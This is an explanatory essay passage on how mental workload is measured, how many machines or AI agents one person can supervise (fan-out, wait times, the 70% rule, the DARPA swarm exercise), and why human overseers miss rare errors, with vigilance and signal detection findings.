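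Measuring bodily signals doesn't require the person to do anything extra. Under mental demand, the heart tends to beat faster and more evenly, and the pupils widen. Electrodes on the scalp pick up changes in the brain's rhythms, and light sensors on the forehead estimate how much oxygen the blood at the front of the brain carries. However, pupils also respond to screen brightness, and the heart responds to exercise and worry. Resting heart rates also differ between people, so researchers usually look at the change from each person's resting baseline.

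### Measures that disagree

*The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) is probably the most thorough comparison of these methods in the same people. In the study, 150 people worked through four scenarios in a simulation of an unmanned ground vehicle. They looked for threatening figures in a video, changes in the symbols on a map, or both at once. Sensors recorded their brain rhythms, heartbeat, eye movements, blood flow to the brain and oxygen at the front of the brain, and they also rated their workload.

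The time people's eyes rested on one spot and an index calculated from brain rhythms both differed between doing one job and doing two. Other measures differed between the two single jobs but were worse at separating one job from two. The individual measures were also reliable, in that people who scored high on a measure in one scenario tended to score high on it in the others.

Yet Matthews and colleagues found no general workload factor, meaning no single underlying quantity that would make people who scored high on one measure score high on the others. Correlations between the NASA-TLX and the bodily signals were hardly larger than chance would produce. Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber (2014) report in *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* that each factor they did find belonged to a single system of the body.

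Workload measures can all respond to demand on average and still give conflicting results for individual operators. Suppose that when a task gets harder, Ann's workload rating rises by 30 points and her heart rate by 2 beats a minute, while Ben's rating rises by 5 points and his heart rate by 12 beats. Both measures go up on average, but they give a manager opposite answers about whether Ann or Ben is closer to overload.

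In one partial exception, Matthews and colleagues found that how much each person's heart rate variability changed between easy and demanding conditions correlated with how much the oxygen at the front of their brain changed, which suggested that both measures partly reflect effort.

The measures can also differ on which task is harder. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock discuss four simulation studies in which greater demands always raised the ratings but produced a different pattern of bodily responses each time. In one of them, 81 people in a simulated nuclear control room checked that controls were set correctly, watched gauges for changes, and operated controls.

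| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | watching gauges was hardest |
| Oxygen at the front of the brain | watching gauges was hardest |
| Brain rhythms | watching gauges was easiest |
| Blood flow to the left side of the brain | checking controls was hardest |
| Heart rate | checking controls was hardest |
| Variability of the heartbeat | no difference |

A plant designer who wanted to lighten the most demanding job would have chosen a different one depending on which sensor was available.

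Smaller studies had similar results. *Mental workload measurement* (Vreede, 2018) tested 20 tugboat captains in a simulator. Only a few measures responded to the difficulty of the scenario, and their correlations didn't indicate a single kind of workload. *Investigating The Universality And Comprehensive Ability Of Measures To Assess The State Of Workload* (Abich, 2013) looked for one measure or set of measures that would work for two quite different tasks, found none, and recommended choosing a new set for each task.

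Imprecise instruments could explain some of this. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock acknowledge that some studies find agreement between the measures, and that it may be stronger when researchers follow the same person over time. But they doubt the measures would be interchangeable even if the instruments were perfect. A person's judgment of the work, their body's response and how they divide their attention are different things, and there is no strong reason why they should rise and fall together.

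### When ratings and performance part ways

The disagreement matters more to an employer because the ratings also don't show who is making mistakes. The table gives some of the correlations that Matthews, De Winter and Hancock collected from experiments with demanding tasks. A negative number in the third column means that people who reported more workload did worse.

| Task | People | Overall workload | Performance scale (high is poor) | Effort scale |
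|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for faint signals, 36 minutes | 187 | −0.12 | −0.37 | 0.24 |
| Watching for signals that require thought, 36 minutes | 101 | −0.31 | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| Arithmetic under time pressure | 112 | −0.35 | −0.42 | 0.06 |
| Spotting changes on a map | 150 | −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| Spotting threats on video | 150 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.01 |

High overall workload went with worse performance on only four of the ten tasks in their full list. The strongest correlation, −0.35, accounts for 12% of the differences between people. The fourth column shows that participants often had some idea of how well they had done, but the overall score dilutes this with five other ratings. In the two watching tasks, people who reported more effort did better.

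Ratings and performance can therefore move in opposite directions, which researchers call dissociation. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, ran three experiments and found that ratings depended more on the number of tasks a person was doing at once than on whether those tasks competed for the same mental resources. Wickens and Yeh (1988), in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, developed this into a theory. In their theory, performance depends on how much mental resource a person invests, how efficiently they use it, and how much their tasks compete for it, while ratings mainly depend on how much they invest and how much they have to hold in working memory.

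Suppose a reviewer gets a bonus for every bug found, starts reading each line, and catches 80% of errors instead of 60%. The reviewer's workload rating might rise from 50 to 70, and a manager could mistake this for overload even though the reviewer's work had improved. Ratings can also stay the same when errors increase. Following two written logs at once should cause more errors than following one written log and one spoken report, because reading one log interferes with reading the other. But the reviewer may give both combinations about the same rating because each involves two tasks.

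Ratings could therefore share the main flaw of counting agents, because supervising three agents doing trivial chores may feel like more work than supervising one agent restructuring a payment system.

Peter Hancock and Gerald Matthews (2019), in *Workload and Performance*, also discuss insensitivity, where workload or performance changes while the other stays the same. Some of these cases are a good reason to use ratings. A reviewer may keep catching 80% of errors as the queue grows, but only by working much harder, and a rising workload rating would then give an early warning that the hit rate doesn't. Hart similarly argues that good performance on a difficult task may put an unacceptable strain on the person, so designers need to know about both the performance and the strain.

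### Does workload exist?

Some critics think the measures disagree because there is no single thing for them to measure. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel accused their field of treating everyday ideas as science. Their main example was complacency, but the criticism applies to workload too. An investigator who blames an accident on excessive workload may only be saying that the operator couldn't cope. Dekker and Hollnagel complained that such explanations replace one label with another, are hard to prove wrong, and get applied to situations they were never meant for.

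Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in a 2008 paper defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments support these concepts, that workload is distinct from performance, and that it can be used to make falsifiable predictions. For example, if two pilots fly equally well, the one with the lower workload should cope better with an extra task. They also described how workload assessments had improved aircraft design.

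This is a good answer to the charge that workload is an empty concept, because the prediction about the pilots is testable, but it is a weaker answer to the later evidence from Matthews and colleagues. A secondary task could predict who copes with more work even if a questionnaire and a heart monitor predicted it poorly. In that case, the secondary task would be useful rather than a general quantity called workload.

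De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, proposed a compromise that distinguishes two kinds of measurement. Representational measurement assigns numbers to a property that exists independently of the procedure, such as mass. In operational measurement, the procedure defines the quantity, and the numbers are useful if they predict something. De Winter places workload closer to the operational kind. On this view, the developer's 67 records how someone filled in a form, and it is useful only if a 67 tends to precede missed errors or another outcome people care about.

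De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, agree that mental workload has no standard unit, but they don't think a questionnaire is enough to measure it. They compare mental workload to lifting a box. Anyone can measure the force needed, but how hard the lifting is depends on the person's fitness.

The two most cited works on workload define it differently. Hart and Staveland call it the cost to a person of achieving a level of performance, while Wickens and colleagues compare demand with supply. The second definition sets a limit at the point where demand equals supply. The NASA-TLX is based on the first, which sets no such limit, so no score on it automatically means that demand has exceeded supply.

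De Winter and Eisma (2024) renewed the criticism in *Ergonomics & Human factors*. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) objected that they had ignored important evidence, including a meta-analysis of 243 studies of situation awareness. In that analysis, 89% of the studies that used objective measures found that these predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. Mica Endsley, who carried out the analysis, also developed one of the best-known measures of this kind. Her results support measuring what operators know about the situation, which is different from asking them how hard they are working.

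### The search for a red line

A red line is the point where a task demands more than a person can give and performance starts to decline. Wickens, in a contribution to Gore (2011), *Workload as a Performance Shaping Factor for Human Performance Models*, says the designer's question is "how much workload is too much". Researchers have proposed red lines of 40 to 50 on another rating scale, the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT). But Mitchell and Samms report in *Predicting the Consequences of Workload Management Strategies with Human Performance Modeling* that researchers have not agreed on a threshold, despite many years of research.

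In 2006, Hart thought researchers were still "a long way from defining a useful 'redline'" for the NASA-TLX that would apply across tasks. One reason is that people adapt their use of the scale to the range of tasks in the experiment, and a very different task just beforehand can change how they rate the next one. A score of 67 from someone who has only supervised one agent may not mean the same as a 67 from someone who has supervised ten. Hart suggested that a meta-analysis might help, and Grier later carried out one of overall scores in *How High is High?*. Comparing a 67 with those scores can show whether it is unusually high, but not whether the operator is overloaded.

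Mitchell and Samms model soldiers' workload for the US Army Research Laboratory, using software that adds up the estimated demands of everything a crew member is doing at once, on seven scales that include vision, hearing and speech. They report that modellers had at various times used a single overload limit of 60, 40 or 7 for this total. A tank driver might score 200 and a loader 60, so both counted as overloaded under a limit of 40, even in the unmodified tank. The driver's score fell to 31 when the tank stood still.

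They therefore stopped using one limit for everybody. They calculated each crew member's average and highest workload in the existing tank for each part of a mission, and checked whether a new design exceeded those values. This is a sensible way to compare designs, but it only shows whether the new tank is more demanding than the old one. If the old tank already overloaded its driver, a limit based on that driver's workload is too high.

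Weak correlations would make even a local red line unreliable. Suppose an employer gives the NASA-TLX to a large group of reviewers, whose ratings and performance both follow a bell curve and correlate at −0.35, the strongest figure in the table above. If the employer reduces the workload of the fifth of reviewers with the highest ratings, it will help only about 36% of the worst-performing fifth, compared with 20% if it chose reviewers at random.

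Comparing people with their own earlier ratings might work better. But employees have reasons to adjust their answers if the ratings determine how many agents they get. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock argue that rating one's workload is also a judgment about oneself, unlike reading a thermometer. A moderate rating can mean "I am fulfilling my duties", and a high one "I am being exploited".

A person's capacity may not be fixed either. *In search of the redline* summarises work on a theory that attention is malleable, which implies that capacity can shrink when there is little to do. If so, a developer who has watched three quiet agents all morning might reach their limit sooner than a busier colleague would when all three agents need help. A cap on the share of time a person is busy, such as the 70% that some engineers use, doesn't require a theory of attention, but it doesn't measure how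 hard the person finds the work.

### Detecting overload from sensors

A computer that recognised overload from bodily signals could reduce an overseer's load without asking them to rate their workload. Researchers have tried to estimate workload from wearable sensors in an exercise with about 100 robots. Researchers usually build such a detector by recording people during easy and difficult tasks and training a program to tell the recordings apart.

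Bodily measures can indicate workload reasonably well under controlled conditions. In a recent experiment with 14 airline pilots, measures of brain activity and heartbeat distinguished four levels of difficulty in an hour-long simulated flight. Combining different kinds of measures also helps. In the vehicle simulation with 150 people, four questionnaire scores and three bodily measures together explained 40% of the differences in how well people spotted changes on the map. But none of the bodily measures predicted how well the same people spotted threats on video.

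Transfer to new tasks is a more serious problem. In one project, researchers trained a separate workload model for each participant on standard laboratory tests of memory and attention and on an aviation exercise that combined four tasks. The models were accurate within a task but did poorly when applied to a different one.

Part of the reason may be that the same signal can mean different things. The heartbeat usually becomes more even under mental demand. But in a drone simulation, when the number of drones rose from two to six and people had less time, it became less even. This may be because the participants were also trying to control their emotions. A detector trained on the usual pattern would have rated their strain as lower.

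A program may also work poorly on new people. As Matthews, De Winter and Hancock point out, individuals differ widely in which signals respond to mental demand, so a program trained on people whose heartbeat changes may miss overload in someone whose brain rhythms change instead. Published accuracy figures can overstate how well a program works on new people if the researchers trained and tested it on different seconds of the same recordings. Neighbouring seconds can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to workload, such as a slightly slipped sensor, so the program can score well by recognising the recording. Testing it on new people is much closer to what an employer would need.

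Even a detector that passed this test would usually have learned to recognise the condition the experimenters called difficult, rather than overload itself. Some people in that condition cope well, and some in the easy condition make mistakes. To detect overload in code reviewers, researchers would need recordings from when reviewers missed errors they would normally have caught, and a reviewer who misses an error usually doesn't know it at the time.

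## How many machines can one operator supervise?

Robotics researchers can set limits by timing the work, without measuring the operator's strain. They use two measurements to estimate fan-out, the number of machines one operator can supervise at acceptable performance. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to acceptable performance.

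Each machine runs alone for NT and then needs the operator for IT, so it takes up IT / (NT + IT) of the operator's time. The operator has no time left when these shares add up to one, which happens at

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The 1 is the machine the operator is dealing with, and NT / IT is how many others the operator can deal with before that machine needs help again. If a machine runs for 600 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention, fan-out is 600 / 60 + 1 = 11. The calculation is much like Senders's sum for a panel of dials.

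The formula assumes that the machines are identical, that a problem with one never affects another, and that the operator never delays. With 11 machines, the operator would have to notice each problem immediately, switch to it instantly and work without a break, and the problems would have to arrive exactly one after another.

Designers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026), a system for supervising inspection drones, used it to choose fleet sizes for a study. In pilot tests, each drone needed the operator's attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were take-offs, which lasted about 5 seconds, and the rest lasted 38 or 51 seconds, depending on the problem. With these times, the formula gives about 9 to 12 drones per operator.

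### The cost of waiting

If two machines need help at once, one of them has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added wait time (WT), which is how long a machine that needs help goes without it:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the machines in the example wait 120 seconds on average, fan-out falls from 11 to 600 / 180 + 1 = 4.3, or about 4 machines.

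The formula treats all waiting as if it used up the operator's time. That makes sense when the operator is idle because they haven't noticed a problem. But when a machine waits in a queue, the operator is busy with another machine, and the formula has already counted that work as interaction time.

Waits also depend on the number of machines. The table uses a standard queueing model in which running times vary randomly around 600 seconds, interaction times vary randomly around 60 seconds, and the operator notices every problem immediately. The last column shows the fan-out you would calculate from the waits measured with that many machines.

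| Machines | Time operator is busy | Average wait (seconds) | Fan-out including that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 19 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 52% | 38 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 66% | 65 | 5.8 |
| 11 | 84% | 129 | 4.2 |

A company that measured waits with 11 machines would conclude that an operator can handle about 4. If it then measured waits with 4 machines, it would conclude that the operator can handle 8. The estimate equals the number of machines used in the measurement at between 6 and 7 machines, but finding that point requires knowing how waits change with the number of machines.

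The number of machines one operator can supervise also depends on the controls. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), remote operators helped automated vehicles that had stopped at road works. The average wait per request grew with the number of requests. At every level of demand, the wait was shortest when operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they used a method called trajectory guidance.

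### Twelve people and four drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured waits in a simulated military mission. Twelve people, nine with some experience as pilots, each supervised four drones sent to destroy targets. The drones flew themselves, but the operators had to change routes when something unexpected happened, decide when to arm and fire, and answer questions from a simulated commander. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

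The experiment compared four levels of automation, with three people at each level.

| Level | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | listed the schedule in a text table |
| Passive | drew the schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | also pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested changes |
| Superactive | drew the timeline, and armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds |

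Cummings and Mitchell divided the drones' waits into three kinds.

| Source of the wait | When it counted | Mean (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | from selecting a drone to sending it a solution | 81.5 | 57.6 |
| Queue | while the operator was helping another drone | 35.0 | 43.4 |
| Lost situation awareness | while a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing | 263.7 | 239.7 |

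Interaction time already includes the interaction wait, so WT includes only the other two waits. Including them lowered the predicted capacity by 36% even at the superactive level of automation, where the software did the most, and by up to 67% at lower levels.

Most of the waiting (63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one) happened because operators hadn't realised that a drone needed them. Some forgot to fire and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a danger zone. The active display seems to have made things worse when there was a lot to replan, because operators became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected the drones.

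With only three people at each level, one inattentive person could have changed a result considerably, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. They also treated inactivity as a sign of lost situation awareness, though an operator who isn't clicking may be thinking.

The 36% to 67% reduction comes from entering the measured waits into the revised formula. The experiment also couldn't show whether the number of drones people can handle really falls by that much, because every operator had four drones throughout. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, which shortens neglect time but doesn't make the operator think faster, so the same person might manage more drones at normal speed.

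### Does fan-out predict the best team size?

Testing the formula properly requires varying the number of machines. Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood did this in early work on fan-out, using simulated robots that searched an area. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), they found diminishing returns beyond about 8 robots and suspected that this number depended heavily on the task.

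*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared several versions of fan-out with how people actually performed. Twelve people directed teams of 2, 4, 6 or 8 simulated robots, which had eight minutes to carry objects out of a maze before it blew up. For a robot to pick up an object, the operator had to find a given city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for identifying something on video. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots left inside.

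People collected more objects as team size increased to about six robots, but they lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six, which none of the formulas predicted consistently.

The original formula gave higher estimates when people had more robots, because neglect time increased with team size. People with two robots fussed over their routes and interrupted them early, while people with eight left them alone for longer and sent them deeper into the maze. Neglect time therefore partly reflects how the operator behaves, so timing one person with two machines is a poor guide to how long each machine would run unattended in a team of eight.

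Adding wait times made the estimates fairly consistent across team sizes, but too low. Cummings and Mitchell had presented their formula as a cautious upper limit, but here people did best with more robots than it allowed. Another method also accounted for how well each robot performed with and without attention. It predicted a best team size of 3 using data from the teams of 2, 4 and 8 robots, and 5 using data from the teams of 6.

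Crandall and Cummings had more success with a simulation of the whole team. It used recordings of how robots progressed with and without help, how long people took to choose a robot and which one they chose. Its predictions followed the real scores, though they were less accurate when the simulated team was much larger or smaller than the recorded one.

*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) reports another study in the same maze, with 16 people. Four to six robots again worked best. Anyone with eight could have left two outside the maze and done about as well as with six, but only three people did so. Part of the decline with larger teams therefore came from people using too many robots, which a formula based on timings doesn't include. An employer can't assume that people will stop adding machines when they reach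 their limit.

Other models let the operator's attention change during the work. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* that busier operators left vehicles waiting longer, and that adding this relationship to a simulation improved its predictions. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) combined the timings used in fan-out with a record of where the operator was looking to predict, moment by moment, when an operator would fail to keep a drone out of a hazard. When the model also alerted the operator at those moments, the damage rate halved.

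This is more useful than a fixed limit because the warning comes while there is still time to act. But the comparison group received no alerts, so simpler alerts might have worked just as well. The model also requires the hazards' locations as input. If a coding agent's dangerous actions were known in advance, a program could simply block them.

### The 70% rule

Some engineers cap an operator's busy time, or utilisation, at 70%, following a rule that performance suffers above that level. In the example with 600 and 60 seconds, each machine takes up 9% of the operator's time, so the cap allows 7 machines instead of 11.

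*Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis) traces the rule to a 1978 study in which Schmidt used a queueing model of air traffic control. The average delay before a controller dealt with a task rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) found that people redirecting cruise missiles did significantly worse above 70% utilisation, and a 2010 study of people supervising several drones found a similar effect.

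The rule therefore has some experimental as well as theoretical support. But queueing theory doesn't predict a sudden change at 70%, and the point at which delays become unacceptable depends on how long a machine can safely wait. An hour's delay may not matter for a coding agent waiting for a review of finished work, but a few seconds could be too long for one that is deleting files.

Lee and colleagues found no threshold in their own experiment. They had 28 people set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, with breaks of 8 to 30 seconds between stretches of work. Errors rose steadily with utilisation. On the line that fits their results, people made errors on 28% of tasks at 33% utilisation, 33% at 70%, and 36% at 90%. (These figures describe the time since the start of the last break, so low utilisation partly means that a person had just rested. They don't show what would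 happen to someone who was 33% busy all day.)

Average utilisation also hides moments when several machines need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a person had to rescue one robot as it practised four tasks. Ten such robots would keep a person busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, well within the 70% rule. The same measurements give a fan-out of about 119 for the easiest task and 34 for the most demanding. But *Reverse to Advance* cautions that average utilisation puts no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

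### One commander and a hundred robots

Most of these estimates are far below the largest field result. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the programme's final exercise, in November 2021, small drones and ground rovers searched a mock town for coded tags that stood for people, bombs and pieces of intelligence. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with the robots moving through it.

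Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years, so they may have coped much better than a newly trained operator would.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds by combining scores for mental, visual, auditory, speech and physical load. They used a chest strap that recorded heartbeat, breathing and posture, a microphone, and a noise meter. Programs they had trained on people supervising a single simulated aircraft converted the readings into scores. A combined score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload.

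The commander's headset couldn't be worn with an eye tracker, so the researchers used a model's average for visual load. This gap is serious because one commander considered vision the largest part of the workload, and a constant can't show when visual demands peak. On some shifts they also used a model's average for speech. The noise meter failed at some point on every shift, and they replaced its bad readings with random values typical of the good ones. Stress also seems to have raised the physical scores of a commander who wasn't moving much. These problems add to the general doubts about whether any workload score identifies overload.

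Subject to those limitations, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) were in the overload range, which is about half an hour in 17 hours of recordings. The longest unbroken period in that range lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. Adams says in an Oregon State University article, *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, that the estimates crossed the threshold often but only for a few minutes at a time.

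Overload had little to do with the number of vehicles. The table leaves out three of the twelve recorded shifts, in which the size of the swarm changed a great deal.

| Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Estimates in the overload range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 140 | 50 | 0% (two commanders) |

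The highest share of estimates in the overload range came from a shift with 26 simulated vehicles. The shift with 91 real vehicles also had a high share, but important visitors were watching its first 35 minutes, when the team tried to launch everything at once. In those minutes, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5% afterwards. The longest spell of overload came on another day, when the communications network kept failing and the commander struggled to send orders to about 30 simulated vehicles.

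In this exercise, the team prepared a plan before each mission. The commander supervised the vehicles by starting the plan's phases and adding orders called tactics, such as "surveil this building". Software could then choose suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles found their own routes, tried to clear their own blockages and flew home when their batteries ran low. In the Oregon State University article, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

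Many other team members helped by changing batteries, watching for safety problems and running the software that passed on orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a team in the same programme, lists five human roles, including a "swarm health engineer" and field support staff. The ratio of robots to commanders leaves out all this work.

Adams and colleagues measured how hard the commanders worked, but not how many of the robots' errors they noticed. Robots inside buildings were out of contact, so nobody could watch them. The exercise provides good evidence that one trained person can direct a hundred robots through a mission, but much less evidence that one person can catch their mistakes.

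### Counting groups instead of machines

A fan-out of about 4 can be consistent with one operator directing a swarm of 100 robots. If the operator gives orders to groups of 25, and each group needs as much attention as one machine in the earlier example, then 4 groups contain 100 robots. With groups of 50, the same operator could direct 200 robots while still handling 4 groups, because the software lets each order direct more robots.

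Some control methods let an operator give the same order to any number of robots. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the operator uses gestures to show where the swarm should go, and software turns the gestures into a target pattern and sends it to every rover. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a similar method in which robots continually adjust their paths to cover the areas the operator has marked. The paper argues that the operator doesn't need to manage each robot, but leaves tests of the operator's mental load for later work.

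The saving in workload disappears when robots need individual attention. Both commanders in the DARPA exercise said that choosing specific vehicles for an order increased their workload, and one called it "not only tedious, but error prone". They had to choose specific vehicles, for example, when real and simulated ones were mixed and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people nearby.

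These exceptions can overload an operator. Suppose the operator has 4 groups of 25 robots, and each group needs 60 seconds of attention after every 600 seconds of running alone. The groups take up 36% of the operator's time. If each robot also needs a minute of individual help every ten hours, the total rises to 53%. If each needs that minute every two hours, the total is 120%, and the operator can't keep up even though the orders are no harder to give. The limit therefore depends on how many separate orders and problems there are, how long each takes, and how often they coincide.

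A NASA study by Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, makes this distinction clearer. Every pilot supervised 12 simulated delivery drones, but each sudden airspace closure affected only two or four of them. The researchers used data from ten pilots to predict whether ratings of effort would be high or low. The total number of drones couldn't help with this prediction because it never changed. The best combination of measurements was the number of drones affected and the time until the pilot sent the first new route, which together predicted the rating correctly 76% of the time.

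The total number of machines can still matter to the person watching them. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people considered a swarm task harder when more robots were active, especially in longer sessions. More machines can also produce more results to check. A developer can start twenty coding agents with one instruction, but if each agent changes a different part of the program, the developer has twenty sets of changes to review.

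## Why do overseers miss rare errors when the load is low?

Suppose an overseer checks one agent action every ten seconds, and 1% of the actions are wrong. The uncertainty about whether an action is right or wrong is

H = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 = 0.08 bits

or 0.008 bits per second, which is less than a thousandth of the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour. If each check takes four seconds, the overseer is busy 40% of the time, well under the 70% cap. Both measures predict an easy job, yet people who do jobs like this often miss errors.

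### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more of them as their watch went on. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that this happened even though the operators were extensively trained and obviously motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first results in 1948.

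Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face. It usually jumped 0.3 inches each second but occasionally jumped 0.6 inches, and they had to press a key when they saw one of these double jumps (See, 2014, *Vigilance*). There were 12 double jumps in 20 minutes according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, or about 12 in half an hour according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*. At either rate, at most 1% of the jumps were double, so the clock presented at most 0.08 bits per second.

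Detections fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. A half-hour break restored them completely. A telephone call an hour into the session, encouraging people to try harder, did the same for a while. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute the call's effect to the interruption rather than the encouragement.

Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It also appears in tasks closer to supervisory control. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had 52 people monitor 16 targets on a simulated radar screen for two hours, with ten changes to detect in each half-hour. They took longer to notice the changes as the session went on.

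The decline may be fairly small, though. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that people got only slightly worse at detecting stationary signals, and that the decline had essentially stopped after about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger declines with moving signals to tired eyes. He also complained that researchers rarely established how many signals people would catch when fresh, so it was hard to tell whether performance had declined or the task had been difficult all along. The same problem affects oversight, since Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through even early in a session.

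### Rare targets

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search displays for a target and report whether it was there. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the older vigilance experiments used brief signals, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. The low-prevalence effect therefore can't be explained by signals disappearing before anyone sees them. A permission request from a coding agent also usually stays in view until the overseer moves on.

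Many important targets appear in fewer than 1% of cases. Screening finds cancer in three or four of every 1,000 women in North America. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those figures don't show how many of the misses are due to rarity, because a tumour or a hidden weapon can be hard to see even when such targets are common.

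### Why rarity makes people stricter

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing an error. Each item gives a reviewer some evidence that something is wrong. Bad items give more on average, but the ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence from good and bad items. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the reviewer decides to report an error. Low sensitivity can make a bad item look like a good one, and a high criterion can keep the reviewer from reporting an item that looked suspicious.

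If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the criterion that gives the fewest mistakes is

k = d′/2 + ln[(1 − P)/P] / d′

where P is prevalence and k is measured in standard deviations above the average correct item. The table applies this to a reviewer with a d′ of 3.

| Prevalence | Best criterion | Errors missed | Correct items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 7% | 7% |
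| 10% | 2.23 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.03 | 51% | 0.1% |

The reviewer is equally able in all three rows. When 1% of items contain errors, the strict criterion leads to about 6 mistakes per 1,000 items, while the criterion from the first row would lead to 67, nearly all of them false alarms. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible is therefore right to use the strict criterion and miss half the errors, unless a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. If it does 99 times as much harm, the best criterion at 1% prevalence goes back to 1.50.

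People's behaviour broadly fits this account. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence made people's criteria stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

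### Depleted or bored?

People also tend to become stricter about what they report as a signal during a long watch, perhaps because they expect too many signals at first. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1978 analysis of 30 studies by A. Craig, who argued that people first report more signals than there are, then cut back until their reports match the true number. If Craig is right, much of the vigilance decrement occurs because people learn that signals are rare.

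Another explanation, called resource theory, is that sustained attention uses up mental resources faster than a person can restore them. In support of this, performance tends to decline faster when more events go by each minute, and people do worse when irregular timing prevents them from resting between events. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that such tasks get high workload ratings even though they look undemanding.

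The rival view is that people's minds wander because there is too little to hold their attention. Mackworth's telephone call fits this view better, since a call can refocus somebody but is unlikely to replenish a depleted resource. Experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours also fit it better, because performance declined little or not at all, although people missed many signals throughout. But when another experimenter asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal.

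The two views make different predictions about sensitivity, which should fall if people are losing the ability to tell signals from noise. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found such falls in most of 138 experimental conditions. Some of these falls may be artefacts. People who already make almost no false alarms can hardly make fewer, so when they become stricter only their hits fall, and the formula then gives a lower sensitivity even if their ability hasn't changed.

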